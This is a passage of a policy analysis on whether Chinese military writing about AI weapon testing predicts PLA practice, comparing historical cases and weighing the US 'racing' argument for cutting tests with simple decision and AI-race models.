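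The purges extend well beyond procurement. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* counts 101 senior officers who have lost their posts or gone missing since 2022. Taylor Fravel, a contributor, calculates that the purges have affected about 52 percent of the PLA's top leadership positions.

The removals could make test results more reliable or less. Removing officers who took bribes should make it harder to buy a good result. Joel Wuthnow, another contributor, expects the replacements to be better educated and more technically literate, which would help them question a company's figures. But Thomas Christensen argues that if Xi removed generals for expressing realistic doubts, their successors will have a strong incentive to send him only good news. An officer might then prefer not to report that the swarm isn't ready for 2027.

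Christensen's argument depends on why Xi removed the generals, which nobody outside the leadership knows. It also applies most clearly to people who report to Xi. An engineer on a test range is many layers below him and may be more afraid of approving a drone that later crashes in front of an inspector.

### What the PLA admits about false results

The Central Military Commission admits that units fake results. According to Lim, its late 2025 disciplinary regulations warn against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results. The commission would have had little reason to mention such fraud if it thought it was rare. But the regulations don't show how often units commit fraud or get caught, and a ban on fabricating training results may not cover equipment trials.

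PLA Daily discusses the problem of bad data in AI quite openly. Lim found about 340 articles since 2018 that connect AI with subjects such as data quality and sampling. There were nine in 2018, 77 in 2025, and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some authors warn that skewed data could make a model direct fire at less important targets, or that narrow training data can produce a model with "high score, low ability". Another 50 to 70 articles a year mention false and concealed reporting.

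But Lim searched the newspaper using several combinations of terms and found no article that discussed both AI and officers who send in false reports under pressure. The articles that mentioned both AI and falsification were about civilian statistics, enemy tampering, or technical flaws in datasets.

Lim distinguishes decision support systems, which rely on human reports, from targeting software, which learns mainly from sensors. This distinction applies only to training, because people write the test reports for both. A drone's software could learn from genuine pictures of trucks and still reach the coastal brigade with a made-up recognition rate in its test report. False reporting could therefore matter as much for intelligent weapons as for headquarters software, and Lim's results include no sign that PLA Daily has discussed this problem.

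### How a strict rule can coexist with weak practice

In the earlier example, a swarm must recognize 190 of 200 trucks under jamming. With a true recognition rate of 85 percent, it would almost never pass if the testers recorded the results accurately. Under the same rule, the same swarm's chance of passing rises to about 11 percent if they record half of the missed trucks as recognized, and to 58 percent if they record two-thirds that way.

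Testers can skew the results without taking bribes. They might decide that a truck behind a tree shouldn't count, or that a drone with a bad camera was unrepresentative. Each decision may be reasonable, but testers under pressure will look harder for reasons to discard failures than successes. The 2027 goals and the short deadlines in many PLA contracts add to that pressure.

Testers can also comply with the rule while making the test easy. If the regulation requires jamming but doesn't specify how much, they can use a weak jammer or tell the operators beforehand which frequency it will use. A senior officer might grant an exemption because the brigade needs drones for an exercise, then leave it in place afterward. Readers of the published rule couldn't tell whether any of this had happened.

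Even test failures that are reported honestly may not reach other units. *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment* (Ye Haiming, Fu Rong and colleagues, 2023) describes a type of equipment that had been through many trials. The PLA could not make full use of the data because the limits on sharing were unclear and there were no common formats. Ye's team wrote standards and built a platform to fix this, so at least one PLA unit was trying to solve the problem. Without such a system, one test range could discover that fog defeats a recognition program while another approves a different drone that uses the same program.

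Testing can also be stricter in practice than the rules require. An engineer who had watched a swarm attack the wrong trucks might refuse to sign its test report even if no regulation mentioned AI. Outsiders would be even less likely to hear about his refusal than about a falsified result, because he would have no reason to publish it and the censors would have several grounds for stopping him if he tried.

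Raising the pass mark would do little to prevent cheating. If the swarm had to recognize 196 trucks instead of 190, more swarms would fail honest tests, but a dishonest tester would only need to change a few more entries. A surprise retest by a team from another theater command would be harder to fake, unless that team's commander was waiting for the same drones and therefore wanted them to pass.

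## How well military writing has forecast weapons policy before

Outsiders can't watch trials on PLA test ranges, but they can check how well military writing has predicted weapons policy in the past. Three cases have enough evidence to assess, though none is a perfect test.

| Case | Who was writing or speaking | Delay before policy moved | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear war plans | Officers, in published books and articles (the frankest versions were secret) | 10 to 12 years for one major change | Ambition for purchases, caution for what leaders believed |
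| Chinese launch on warning | 35 scholars, in a leading PLA textbook | 11 years to a rapid-launch test, and still incomplete | Ambition |
| Chinese jet engines | An industry chief and anonymous insiders | About 11 years for one fighter | Caution about the engine, ambition about the aircraft |

### What Soviet books left out

The Soviet military published a lot about nuclear war, and in the 1970s Americans disagreed about how to read it. Most analysts thought Soviet leaders wanted to avoid such a war but would try to win it if it came. A smaller group thought Soviet leaders expected to win. In 1976 the CIA's director gave a group of outside experts, known as Team B, access to secret intelligence. They concluded that Soviet leaders believed nuclear war "could be fought and won". Joseph Douglass and Amoretta Hoeber argued in a 1979 book that Soviet writings set out specific conditions for victory.

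After the Cold War, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compared such readings with interviews of former Soviet generals, officials and weapons designers. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, describes a much gloomier leadership. In 1968 the head of the main Soviet missile research institute presented modeling at a meeting the defense minister attended. It showed that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. In a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, heard that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, and then had to press a button to order a practice retaliation. General Andriian Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev's hand trembled and that he asked several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

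The results of the 1972 study never circulated. Vitalii Tsygichko, who modeled nuclear war for the General Staff, said the state had to keep up the official belief in victory for ideological reasons. Hines also found two Soviet tactics textbooks from 1966 with the same title and the same editor. The published one was mostly about nuclear war, while the secret one was entirely about fighting with conventional weapons under the threat of a nuclear attack. The military didn't publish this preference for conventional war until 1982, so a careful reader of the open literature could have been wrong about it for 16 years.

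Reassuring material also misled people. The American scholar Raymond Garthoff argued, mainly from open texts and conversations with Soviet diplomats, that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual vulnerability. But Danilevich said they never thought it desirable, and both he and Tsygichko admitted that the Soviet Union had been trying to get ahead of the United States.

Published doctrine was an even worse guide to what the Soviet Union bought. In 1969 its leaders met to choose between two new missiles, the SS-17 and the SS-19, and ended up building both. At one point the country had up to 12 types of intercontinental missile in service. Hines concludes that this happened largely because arms factories and design bureaus wanted to keep producing. Many American analysts instead saw preparations to fight a nuclear war, and most of them never seriously considered that Moscow might be "significantly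 more aggressive in its force building than in its nuclear strategy".

The 1969 meeting also shows that a decision can take years to carry out. The leaders agreed in principle to prepare to launch under attack, which means firing after detecting an enemy launch but before the enemy's warheads land. Hines says Soviet warning and control systems couldn't support this until 1979 (elsewhere in the thesis he says the mid-1970s), and that it became a formal option in 1981 at the earliest. The defense minister, Andrei Grechko, signed the decision but then delayed the stronger silos and mobile missiles that went with it for years.

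The interviews aren't proof either, because retired officials may misremember or want to look peaceful. Two of them disagreed about whether the "Dead Hand", a system for launching missiles automatically after a nuclear attack, had entered service. General Varfolomei Korobushin said it had. Viktor Surikov, who said he helped design it, recalled that the military leadership had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) add in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that the Pentagon official who sponsored the study was not fully persuaded by its claims about the arms industry.

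Soviet authors wrote confidently in public and kept their worst doubts secret. Chinese authors publish many doubts about AI, and these may well be honest. But if the PLA has found a problem as serious as the one Brezhnev heard about in 1972, it is probably not described in open journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*.

### Launch on warning in China

For decades China kept its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles and planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. In December 2013 the Academy of Military Science published a new edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2015) calls it authoritative and says 35 military scholars wrote it. The scholars suggested that once China had confirmed an enemy nuclear launch, it could fire its own missiles before the enemy's missiles landed. They also asked for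 early-warning systems and a faster response.

In *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert*, Kulacki (2016) took this as evidence of a debate inside the military and warned that officers might soon ask Xi to approve the change. He added that Chinese military publications do not always reflect government policy.

His warning has held up well. According to the Heritage Foundation, the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, as it would need to do in a launch on warning. Erickson (2025) summarizes a December 2025 Pentagon report, which says China can detect a missile launch in 90 seconds and raise the alert in three to four minutes. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the same report as saying that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for launch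 on warning. But the change isn't finished. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the Pentagon as saying only that China "probably made progress" in 2024 and will probably keep refining the capability for the rest of the decade.

Official announcements were less helpful than the textbook. In September 2015 China launched an experimental satellite that it said was for communications, and Kulacki could not tell whether it was really for early warning. The Heritage Foundation now lists later satellites with similar names as probable parts of China's early-warning network.

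But the textbook was a poor guide to the size of the arsenal. It said foreign pressure would make even a limited modernization harder, and Chinese analysts said any increase in missiles would be modest. Kulacki put the stockpile at well under 300 warheads and thought China was responsive to pressure not to expand it much. According to Breaking Defense, the stockpile had reached the low 600s by the end of 2024 and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030.

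It was also hard to know in advance which texts to trust. An earlier manual for China's missile force indicated that the PLA might put its nuclear forces on alert after conventional attacks on targets such as large dams. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) thought the 2013 textbook could mean China had dropped this idea.

Giving more weight to influential authors would have made the forecast worse. Chinese leaders had traditionally taken nuclear advice from the scientists who designed the weapons, and the technical experts whom Kulacki's organization interviewed saw no need for launch on warning. Policy then moved toward launch on warning, as the officers wanted. This doesn't show that Xi rejected the scientists' advice. They were also arguing that the change was unnecessary, not that it wouldn't work.

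Reliability should have been a worry here too, because warning systems produce false alarms, especially when they are new. That hasn't stopped China from building one. To guard against false alarms, the textbook required confirmation of an enemy launch, but Kulacki points out that nobody explained how to get it. PLA Daily similarly insists that commanders make the decisions, without explaining how to ensure that they do.

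This forecast is less impressive for two reasons. The Pentagon's analysts have surely read the 2013 textbook, so they may see a silo as evidence of launch on warning partly because the book led them to expect it. The rapid firing in 2024 is better evidence because it was an event, not an interpretation of a building. The textbook's authors may also have had foreign readers in mind. They wrote that deterrence sometimes works better "when different things are said by different people", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a disagreement between PLA authors is real.

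### Unreliable jet engines

The jet-engine case is the closest parallel to AI, because people in China complained about reliability and the air force then had to decide what to fly. China developed the WS-10, or Taihang, engine to replace the Russian AL-31 in its fighters. In 2009 Lin Zuoming, then head of the state aircraft maker AVIC, said the engine's quality was unsatisfactory. *Not top gun yet*, a later news report reposted by 50skyshades, cited anonymous sources who said the engine lacked thrust and needed frequent repairs, including one who called reliability "a major problem".

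The air force seems to have agreed, at least about the single-engine J-10. Janes (2020) reports that all of the roughly 300 main-production J-10s built by 2018 appear to have had Russian engines. In March 2020, 11 years after Lin's criticism, Chinese state television showed what looked like a newly built J-10C with a WS-10 engine.

StrategyPage's *Chinese Engines Travel A Trail Of Tears* (2014) says that in 2010 China announced that the WS-10 would replace the J-10's Russian engine, but soon ordered 123 more of the Russian engines. If that is right, the order was a much better forecast than the announcement. But StrategyPage is not a very reliable source, and the number needs confirmation.

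The air force wasn't equally strict about all its fighters. StrategyPage also says that WS-10s began to appear in 2004 on the J-11, which has two engines. Suppose an engine fails once in 1,000 flights. A J-10 would lose all its power once in 1,000 flights, but a J-11 would do so only once in a million if the two engines failed independently. The air force may have accepted an unreliable engine where a failure would cost least. (It may also have had too few WS-10s for both aircraft.)

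The J-20 stealth fighter had a similar problem. South China Morning Post's *China's new J-20 stealth fighter engine a no-show at Zhuhai air show* reported in 2018 that its intended engine, the WS-15, had failed reliability tests and that, according to an insider, engineers still hadn't found the main cause. The PLA used Russian engines rather than hold back the aircraft. China's WS-10 engine eventually improved. Wang's *Chinese 'Flying Shark' J-15 naval fighter jets* reports that it is used on the J-10, J-11, J-16, J-20 and a new J-15, and cites military analysts who considered it safer and more reliable than the original Russian engines.

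Worries about reliability therefore predicted which engine the J-10 would have, but not whether China would field its new fighters. The PLA could be strict about Chinese engines because Russia sold it better ones. For the coastal brigade's swarm, the equivalent of a Russian engine would be a human operator who picks the targets. If the enemy jams the radio link, the PLA may have no substitute and have to choose between unreliable drones and no drones. The engine case is very weak evidence of which it would choose.

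This case is also less informative about military publications than the other two. The complaints came from an industry chief and leaks, so the case mainly shows whether the PLA acts on a fault it knows about.

### Why software may be different

Engineers can update a drone's targeting software after the brigade receives it, so fielding an early version is less risky. A warning about software should therefore be followed by a shorter delay than the same warning about an engine. The PLA could deliver drones that let a person choose every target, then switch on automatic targeting two years later. Outsiders would see the delivery but probably not the update, although the update would matter more. By contrast, Janes could identify the J-10's new engine from television pictures.

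Updates don't fix everything. They can't give a drone a better camera, and a new version may fail at something the old one did well.

Engine faults also show up in peacetime training flights, so years of flying J-11s would have taught the air force a lot about the WS-10. Training flights reveal much less about how well targeting software works against an enemy's jamming and decoys, unless the PLA imitates them well. The PLA could therefore be less cautious about software simply because it has seen fewer failures.

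Having spares also helps less with software than with engines. A J-11's second engine will usually keep running when the first one breaks, but 40 drones with the same software may all mistake the same bus for a truck. If the air force accepted the WS-10 engine on the J-11 because a second engine made failures less dangerous, that reasoning wouldn't justify fielding a drone swarm.

The delays of about 11 years are also a poor guide to timing for AI, since engineers can retrain a model far faster than they can redesign a turbine. Part of the delay in the nuclear cases came from building satellites, radars and silos. Testing and training for a swarm might still take years, but a journal could publish a worry about recognition software after the PLA has fixed the problem.

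### Why analysts remember the hits

People remember the 2013 textbook's passage on launch on warning because silos and satellites followed. Suppose the book contained 40 proposals and China adopted ten. An analyst who traced those ten changes back to their origins would find that the book had predicted all of them, even though only a quarter of its proposals were adopted. The wrong impression about the size of the arsenal is equally part of the record, but people quote it less often.

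Selective quotation is easier when there is a long literature to draw on. Hines complains that some American analysts in the early 1980s "shamelessly" cited Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as current doctrine. With 30 years of articles to choose from, an analyst could find support for almost any forecast. PLA Daily has published enough about AI since 2018 for analysts to do the same with Chinese writing.

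The selection of cases may also understate restraint, since outsiders seldom hear about weapons that a military decides not to field. The J-10 is an exception because outsiders could see its Russian engines.

Even three clear successes wouldn't prove much, since a method that is right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. A fairer test would be to list every concrete proposal in one edition of the textbook before checking what happened to any of them, and then count how many were never adopted.

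## What the evidence means for the racing argument

Even a perfect forecast of which AI weapons the PLA will field would not settle how much the United States should test its own. The racing argument is that a country must field less-tested military AI because its rival will. It needs four claims, and only one of them is a forecast about Chinese testing:

1. China will field AI weapons without testing them thoroughly.
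2. Those weapons will give the PLA an advantage despite their faults.
3. The United States can match that advantage only by testing less itself.
4. The advantage is worth the additional failures.

### Where the argument comes from

The best-known American source for the claim about Chinese testing is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up. In the report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners saw "little evidence" that competitors had procedures as rigorous as America's. China had published nothing like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and its procedures were "secret, if they exist at all". The commissioners also expected competition to pressure governments to field untested systems.

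Their evidence about China was thin. Their example of a country that uses under-tested weapons was Russia, which had sent poorly performing ground robots to Syria. For China, they cited the Blowfish A3, an export drone that its manufacturer advertised as capable of autonomous strikes. A manufacturer's advertising for an export drone is weak evidence of what the PLA would accept.

The commissioners thought the Pentagon's existing procedures could produce safe and reliable weapons, and they recommended continuing rigorous testing and talking to China about the risks. NSCAI also warned of a "battlefield disadvantage" if the US military failed to adopt the right concepts for using AI. The report therefore supports the claims that China may rush and that AI matters in battle, but not the claim that Americans have to give up tests to keep pace.

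Bresnick writes that Chinese misgivings about AI contradict some American accounts, including the commission's page on Chinese procedures. His finding qualifies the commission's view less than it may seem to, because it concerns opinions and the commission was writing about procedures. The Chinese complaints about missing test standards are also close to what the commission suspected.

Current American policy goes much further. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense. Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment here means roughly that an AI system does what its users intend.) The strategy lists testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive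 any requirement not set by law, and it calls for deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

The public text never names China or claims that any rival tests less than the United States. It says America already leads. Hegseth therefore reaches the racing argument's conclusion without relying on its claim about Chinese testing. An official who agrees with him that speed wins would have no reason to change course after learning that the PLA tests its drones strictly.

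It is also unclear how much testing the strategy would remove. Eliminating a blocker could mean skipping a trial or just finishing the paperwork sooner, and the strategy covers office software as well as swarms. Congress has set some limits. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper, that the defense act signed in December 2025 requires the department to develop performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. The board can't waive that requirement because it is law. Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, is only department policy, so it has less protection.

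### The case for racing

The best reason to race is that delay also gets people killed. Suppose a war over Taiwan starts in 2027 and an American swarm is due to finish its trials in 2028. The early version recognizes 70 out of 100 trucks, and the finished one would recognize 95. Soldiers fighting in 2027 would have to choose between the early version and no swarm.

Units may also find faults that don't show up on a test range. Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands and gather feedback "within days not years". No range can reproduce every situation in a war, so at some point the military will learn more from a month with a brigade than from another month of trials.

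Because the PLA is secretive, the United States also can't verify that it is being careful, and the PLA could switch on automatic targeting with a software update in the first week of a war. American planners who wrongly rely on Chinese restraint may lose the war, which is much worse than fielding some bad drones because they wrongly expected haste.

These are serious arguments, and the one about secrecy seems the hardest to answer. The early swarm example is weaker because it leaves out the other 30 trucks. If the drones simply miss them, 70 is much better than nothing, but if they attack 30 buses or the Americans' own trucks instead, the soldiers might be better off without the swarm.

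The argument from experience supports giving units early versions of a weapon, but it doesn't show that those versions should choose their own targets. A brigade can learn a lot about its drones while a person picks every target, although it won't learn how well the drones choose targets on their own when an enemy jams the radio link.

### What the Chinese warnings can change

Chinese cautionary writing is evidence about whether the PLA will rush. It doesn't help Americans judge whether they could buy weapons faster without cutting tests, or how many accidents they should accept. Its technical content is slightly relevant to whether faulty weapons are useful in battle, but American engineers already have the same doubts about neural networks.

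The claims about Chinese haste and Chinese advantage are also in tension. The worse the PLA tests its weapons, the more likely it is to field faulty ones, but the less useful those weapons will be. An advocate of racing who emphasizes China's poor testing has to explain why the resulting drones would be so dangerous to others and not just to the PLA itself.

If the warnings reflect real restraint, a rush is less likely, at least in peacetime, and the racing argument loses much of its force.

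Even if the warnings are meant for foreign readers, China isn't necessarily rushing in secret, because a government can advertise caution that it actually practices. An analyst who thinks the warnings are for show should ignore them and look at what the PLA fields. When Stokes testified in February 2024, he found open-source information on fielding sparse, and thought that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy enabled by AI. China has shown a good deal more since then, mostly in demonstrations and trials.

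Even a self-interested request for resources is some evidence that the PLA's testing is weak. An institute that asks for a range where it can jam drones is admitting that the PLA doesn't have enough such ranges. It may exaggerate the shortage, but it can't easily invent it, because the officials who would pay for the range can find out what already exists. The request doesn't show that the PLA will field poorly tested drones anyway, as the racing argument assumes, but if the PLA does, those drones will fail more often.

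### A model of the decision

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much these differences matter. The United States can keep its present tests or cut them to get a swarm to its units sooner. Having the swarm sooner is worth 6 if the PLA rushes, because American troops would otherwise face Chinese swarms without one of their own, and 2 if it doesn't. The extra failures from cutting tests subtract 4 in either case.

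If *p* is the chance that the PLA rushes, cutting tests pays when

6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 4,

which means when *p* is above 0.5.

In the earlier probability example, the chance of a rush is 0.533, so cutting tests is slightly better, by 0.13. Another warning article lowers the chance to 0.531 and the benefit to 0.12. News that the PLA has halted a program after failed reliability tests lowers the chance to 0.393, which makes cutting tests worse by 0.43. No number of further articles would change the decision as the halt does, so an official who used these figures could stop reading PLA Daily for this purpose.

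The next table uses the same invented chances for someone who is certain that one reading is right.

| Reading of the warnings | Chance that the PLA rushes | Net result of cutting tests | Gain needed, if the PLA rushes, for cutting tests to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 0.3 | −0.8 | 8.7 |
| A message abroad | 0.7 | +0.8 | 4.9 |
| A bid for resources | 0.6 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Unsure which | 0.533 | +0.13 | 5.8 |

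The last column matters because the gain of 6 depends on the rushed Chinese weapons working fairly well. If the warnings are bids for resources and the PLA's testing is as weak as the institutes suggest, the gain might be only 5. Cutting tests would then no longer be worthwhile, even though the PLA was more likely than not to rush. If Chinese swarms fail so often that the gain drops to 3, cutting tests is never worthwhile, because the gain is smaller than the loss of 4 even if the PLA is certain to rush.

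Hegseth's strategy fits different numbers, in which speed is worth 5 even when the PLA is careful. Cutting tests is then always the better choice, and no evidence about China could change that. Someone who puts the harm from failures at 7 would keep the tests whatever China does. People who seem to be arguing about the PLA may therefore be disagreeing about how useful early drones are or how bad accidents would be.

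The model also shows how much better intelligence would help. If Washington could learn for certain whether the PLA will rush, it would cut tests only when doing so brought a net gain of 2. This would happen 53.3 percent of the time, for an average gain of 1.07, about eight times the 0.13 it gets by cutting tests on a guess. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Bresnick says it is impossible to know which country is ahead in military AI and asks analysts to "right-size the threat". On the model's numbers, a more accurate assessment of the threat would be more worthwhile than almost any change to the tests.

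### When each side reacts to the other

So far the model treats the PLA's choice as fixed, but Chinese officers can read American strategies. Suppose the United States loses 8 if the PLA rushes and Americans keep their tests, and that cutting tests recovers 6 of the 8. The threshold for a fixed *p* is still 0.5. But if cutting tests raised the chance of a Chinese rush from 0.533 to just 0.567, the whole benefit of cutting them would disappear.

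*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every competitor reacts in this way. In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

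A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *se*, the chance of success times how much the team prefers its own success to a rival's. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when *se*/μ equals 1/*n*, so

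*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half. Halving the enmity raises it to 1. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

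Lower enmity helps in every row. Knowing capabilities makes things worse, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.1. This is awkward for Hegseth, who claims an American lead and wants less delay from testing, because in the model a country that is comfortably ahead can take more precautions.

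A country that fields swarms first doesn't win everything, as the winner does in the race model, because its rival can field its own a year later. That weakens the incentive to cut precautions. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally, whereas a swarm that attacks its owner's trucks mostly hurts its owner. The model is a better guide to accidents that could start a war, because both countries would suffer from those.

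It also doesn't follow that secrecy about military AI is good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong and his coauthors study a single contest, while rivals who hold back over a long period need some way to see that the other is doing the same. Knowing how strictly a rival tests is also different from knowing how capable it is.

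There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also brought a larger immediate payoff, but it added to the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

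The two researchers had predicted that people would play more safely under a higher ceiling, but they found no difference between ceilings of 60 and 90 percent. The rival's last move predicted participants' choices, while their general attitudes to risk did not. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 percent. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but that result is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

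Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment. Defense ministries also may not behave like paid volunteers. But if they do, even partly, a public American decision to cut tests would make a Chinese rush more likely.

### Each side fears the other is ahead

Bresnick calls the Chinese authors' belief in an American lead an "inverse anxiety", because American officials and technology executives were worrying that China might overtake the United States or already had. The anxiety is mixed with some hope, since Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly at the Central Military Commission, described intelligentization as a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

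The Chinese belief that America leads makes the warnings harder to interpret. An engineer who thinks that Chinese swarms are unreliable and that American ones are better might want to wait until the Chinese ones work, or he might equally want to field them soon so that the PLA can start catching up. If people who fall behind do take more risks, as the experiment tentatively suggests, this belief is a reason to expect more haste. An analyst who cites the warnings as evidence of restraint should also mention the belief.

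Reported American use of AI in military operations prompted a public warning from China and also gave PLA writers a reason to favor faster adoption. In March 2026, according to Morris and colleagues, China's defense ministry warned against relying too much on AI in lethal decisions. The ministry was answering a question about reports that American forces had used AI in operations related to Venezuela and Iran, and about tensions between the Pentagon and technology companies over military access to AI. PLA commentary on AI also increased, and several articles linked AI to making decisions faster than an adversary could.

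Morris and colleagues call the Chinese criticism hypocritical because the PLA will almost certainly use AI in its own wars. That seems a little harsh, since the ministry asked for human control, which PLA commentators also demand of their own force, and didn't say armies should do without AI. The criticism would be hypocritical if the PLA let its drones choose targets in ways the ministry condemns, but nobody outside China knows whether it will.

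A PLA officer could now make the racing argument in reverse, and with better documents than Americans have. Hegseth's signed strategy calls testing a blocker, whereas Xi publicly asked for "rigorous" testing in July. The officer could add that American standards of human control are looser than they sound. NSCAI concluded that once a person has authorized an attack on a group of targets, the remaining steps can be autonomous and the person is still accountable. That could cover the coastal brigade's single approval for every truck in a ten-kilometer box. (The commissioners did want more frequent approvals in cities and other fast-changing places.)

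The Chinese officer would be making the same mistake as an American who treats a PLA Daily article as a description of Chinese practice. Congress and the Pentagon's own testers may keep American tests much stricter than the strategy suggests, but neither side can easily observe the other's tests.

### Getting weapons sooner without testing less

The racing argument also assumes that testing is what delays American weapons. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, studied how the US services buy AI and found many other causes of delay. Getting permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. An Army system approved for the office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field. The services label their data differently, so testers in one service may have to reformat their data before they can check a model from another.

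The services also don't have to accept each other's evidence. If the Air Force certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy would evaluate it from the beginning and wouldn't have to read the Air Force's results. A common standard of evidence would save months without leaving any system less tested, provided the Navy still tested what is different about ships. Courtney's examples are mostly software, not weapons, so a common standard might save less time for a swarm.

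If such reforms delivered half the benefit of speed in the decision model, cutting tests could add only the other half, worth 3 if the PLA rushes and 1 if it doesn't. The loss from cutting tests would still be 4, so keeping them would be better in either case. The choice depends at least as much on how quickly the Pentagon can handle its paperwork as on what the PLA does.

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) warn governments against assuming they must choose between speed and responsibility. They recommend deciding on acceptable error rates and test methods before asking companies to bid. A company that knew from the start its drones had to recognize 95 percent of trucks under jamming could design for that, which is usually quicker than rebuilding them after a failed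 trial.

Testing can also make a weapon more useful by giving soldiers a reason to trust it. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, argues that tests give commanders a clear idea of a system's limits and should continue for as long as the system is in service. The argument is probably right, but it warrants the same skepticism as a Chinese standards institute's request for standards, because Callahan works for Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

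But some of the conflict is real. The 30-day rule for new models is incompatible with permissions that take three months, and faster paperwork won't help if the trials themselves are too slow. If a contractor replaced a swarm's software every 30 days and a thorough trial took 45, the unit would always be flying software that nobody had finished testing. The Pentagon would have to skip some versions, find a reliable way to test only what had changed, or accept the risk.

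### Talk about testing, or experiment faster?

In 2024 Bresnick concluded that the United States and China should talk about military AI, including standards for testing it. In 2026 Probasco and colleagues, including Bresnick, repeated the call for dialogue and hoped it might eventually produce minimum technical standards. But they also concluded that the PLA's short deadlines should encourage the Pentagon to reform its purchasing and experiment faster.

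These recommendations don't conflict as long as experimenting means building prototypes and finding out what fails. Probasco and colleagues also ask for "responsible" adoption, which suggests they don't want to skip trials to save time. The recommendations conflict when an experiment turns into fielding, for instance when a unit keeps the drones it borrowed for an exercise.

The case for copying the PLA's speed is weaker than the case for dialogue, because the researchers don't know whether the short deadlines produced anything that works. The PLA also isn't fast in every respect. Many of its notices required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the kind of newer company that the Pentagon has special programs to reach.

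Probasco and colleagues also recommend investing in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors. This may be the best response to a rival that is rushing, since poorly tested software should be easier to fool. Decoy trucks that draw half of a Chinese swarm's attacks would reduce the PLA's advantage without fielding an untested American weapon. Decoys would still be useful if the PLA had tested its drones well, though they would probably fool fewer of them.

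Dialogue is also difficult because Americans would be asking China for rigorous testing, which their own strategy calls a blocker. In 2021, NSCAI wanted American negotiators to stress the need for such testing, and thought that pledges to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches could help even if nobody could verify them. It compared the nuclear case to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has less reason to build risky systems if it is confident that the other isn't building them. American negotiators would find it easier to create that confidence about swarms if the Pentagon published the conditions in which it tests them, such as fog, decoys and jamming, even if it kept the scores secret.
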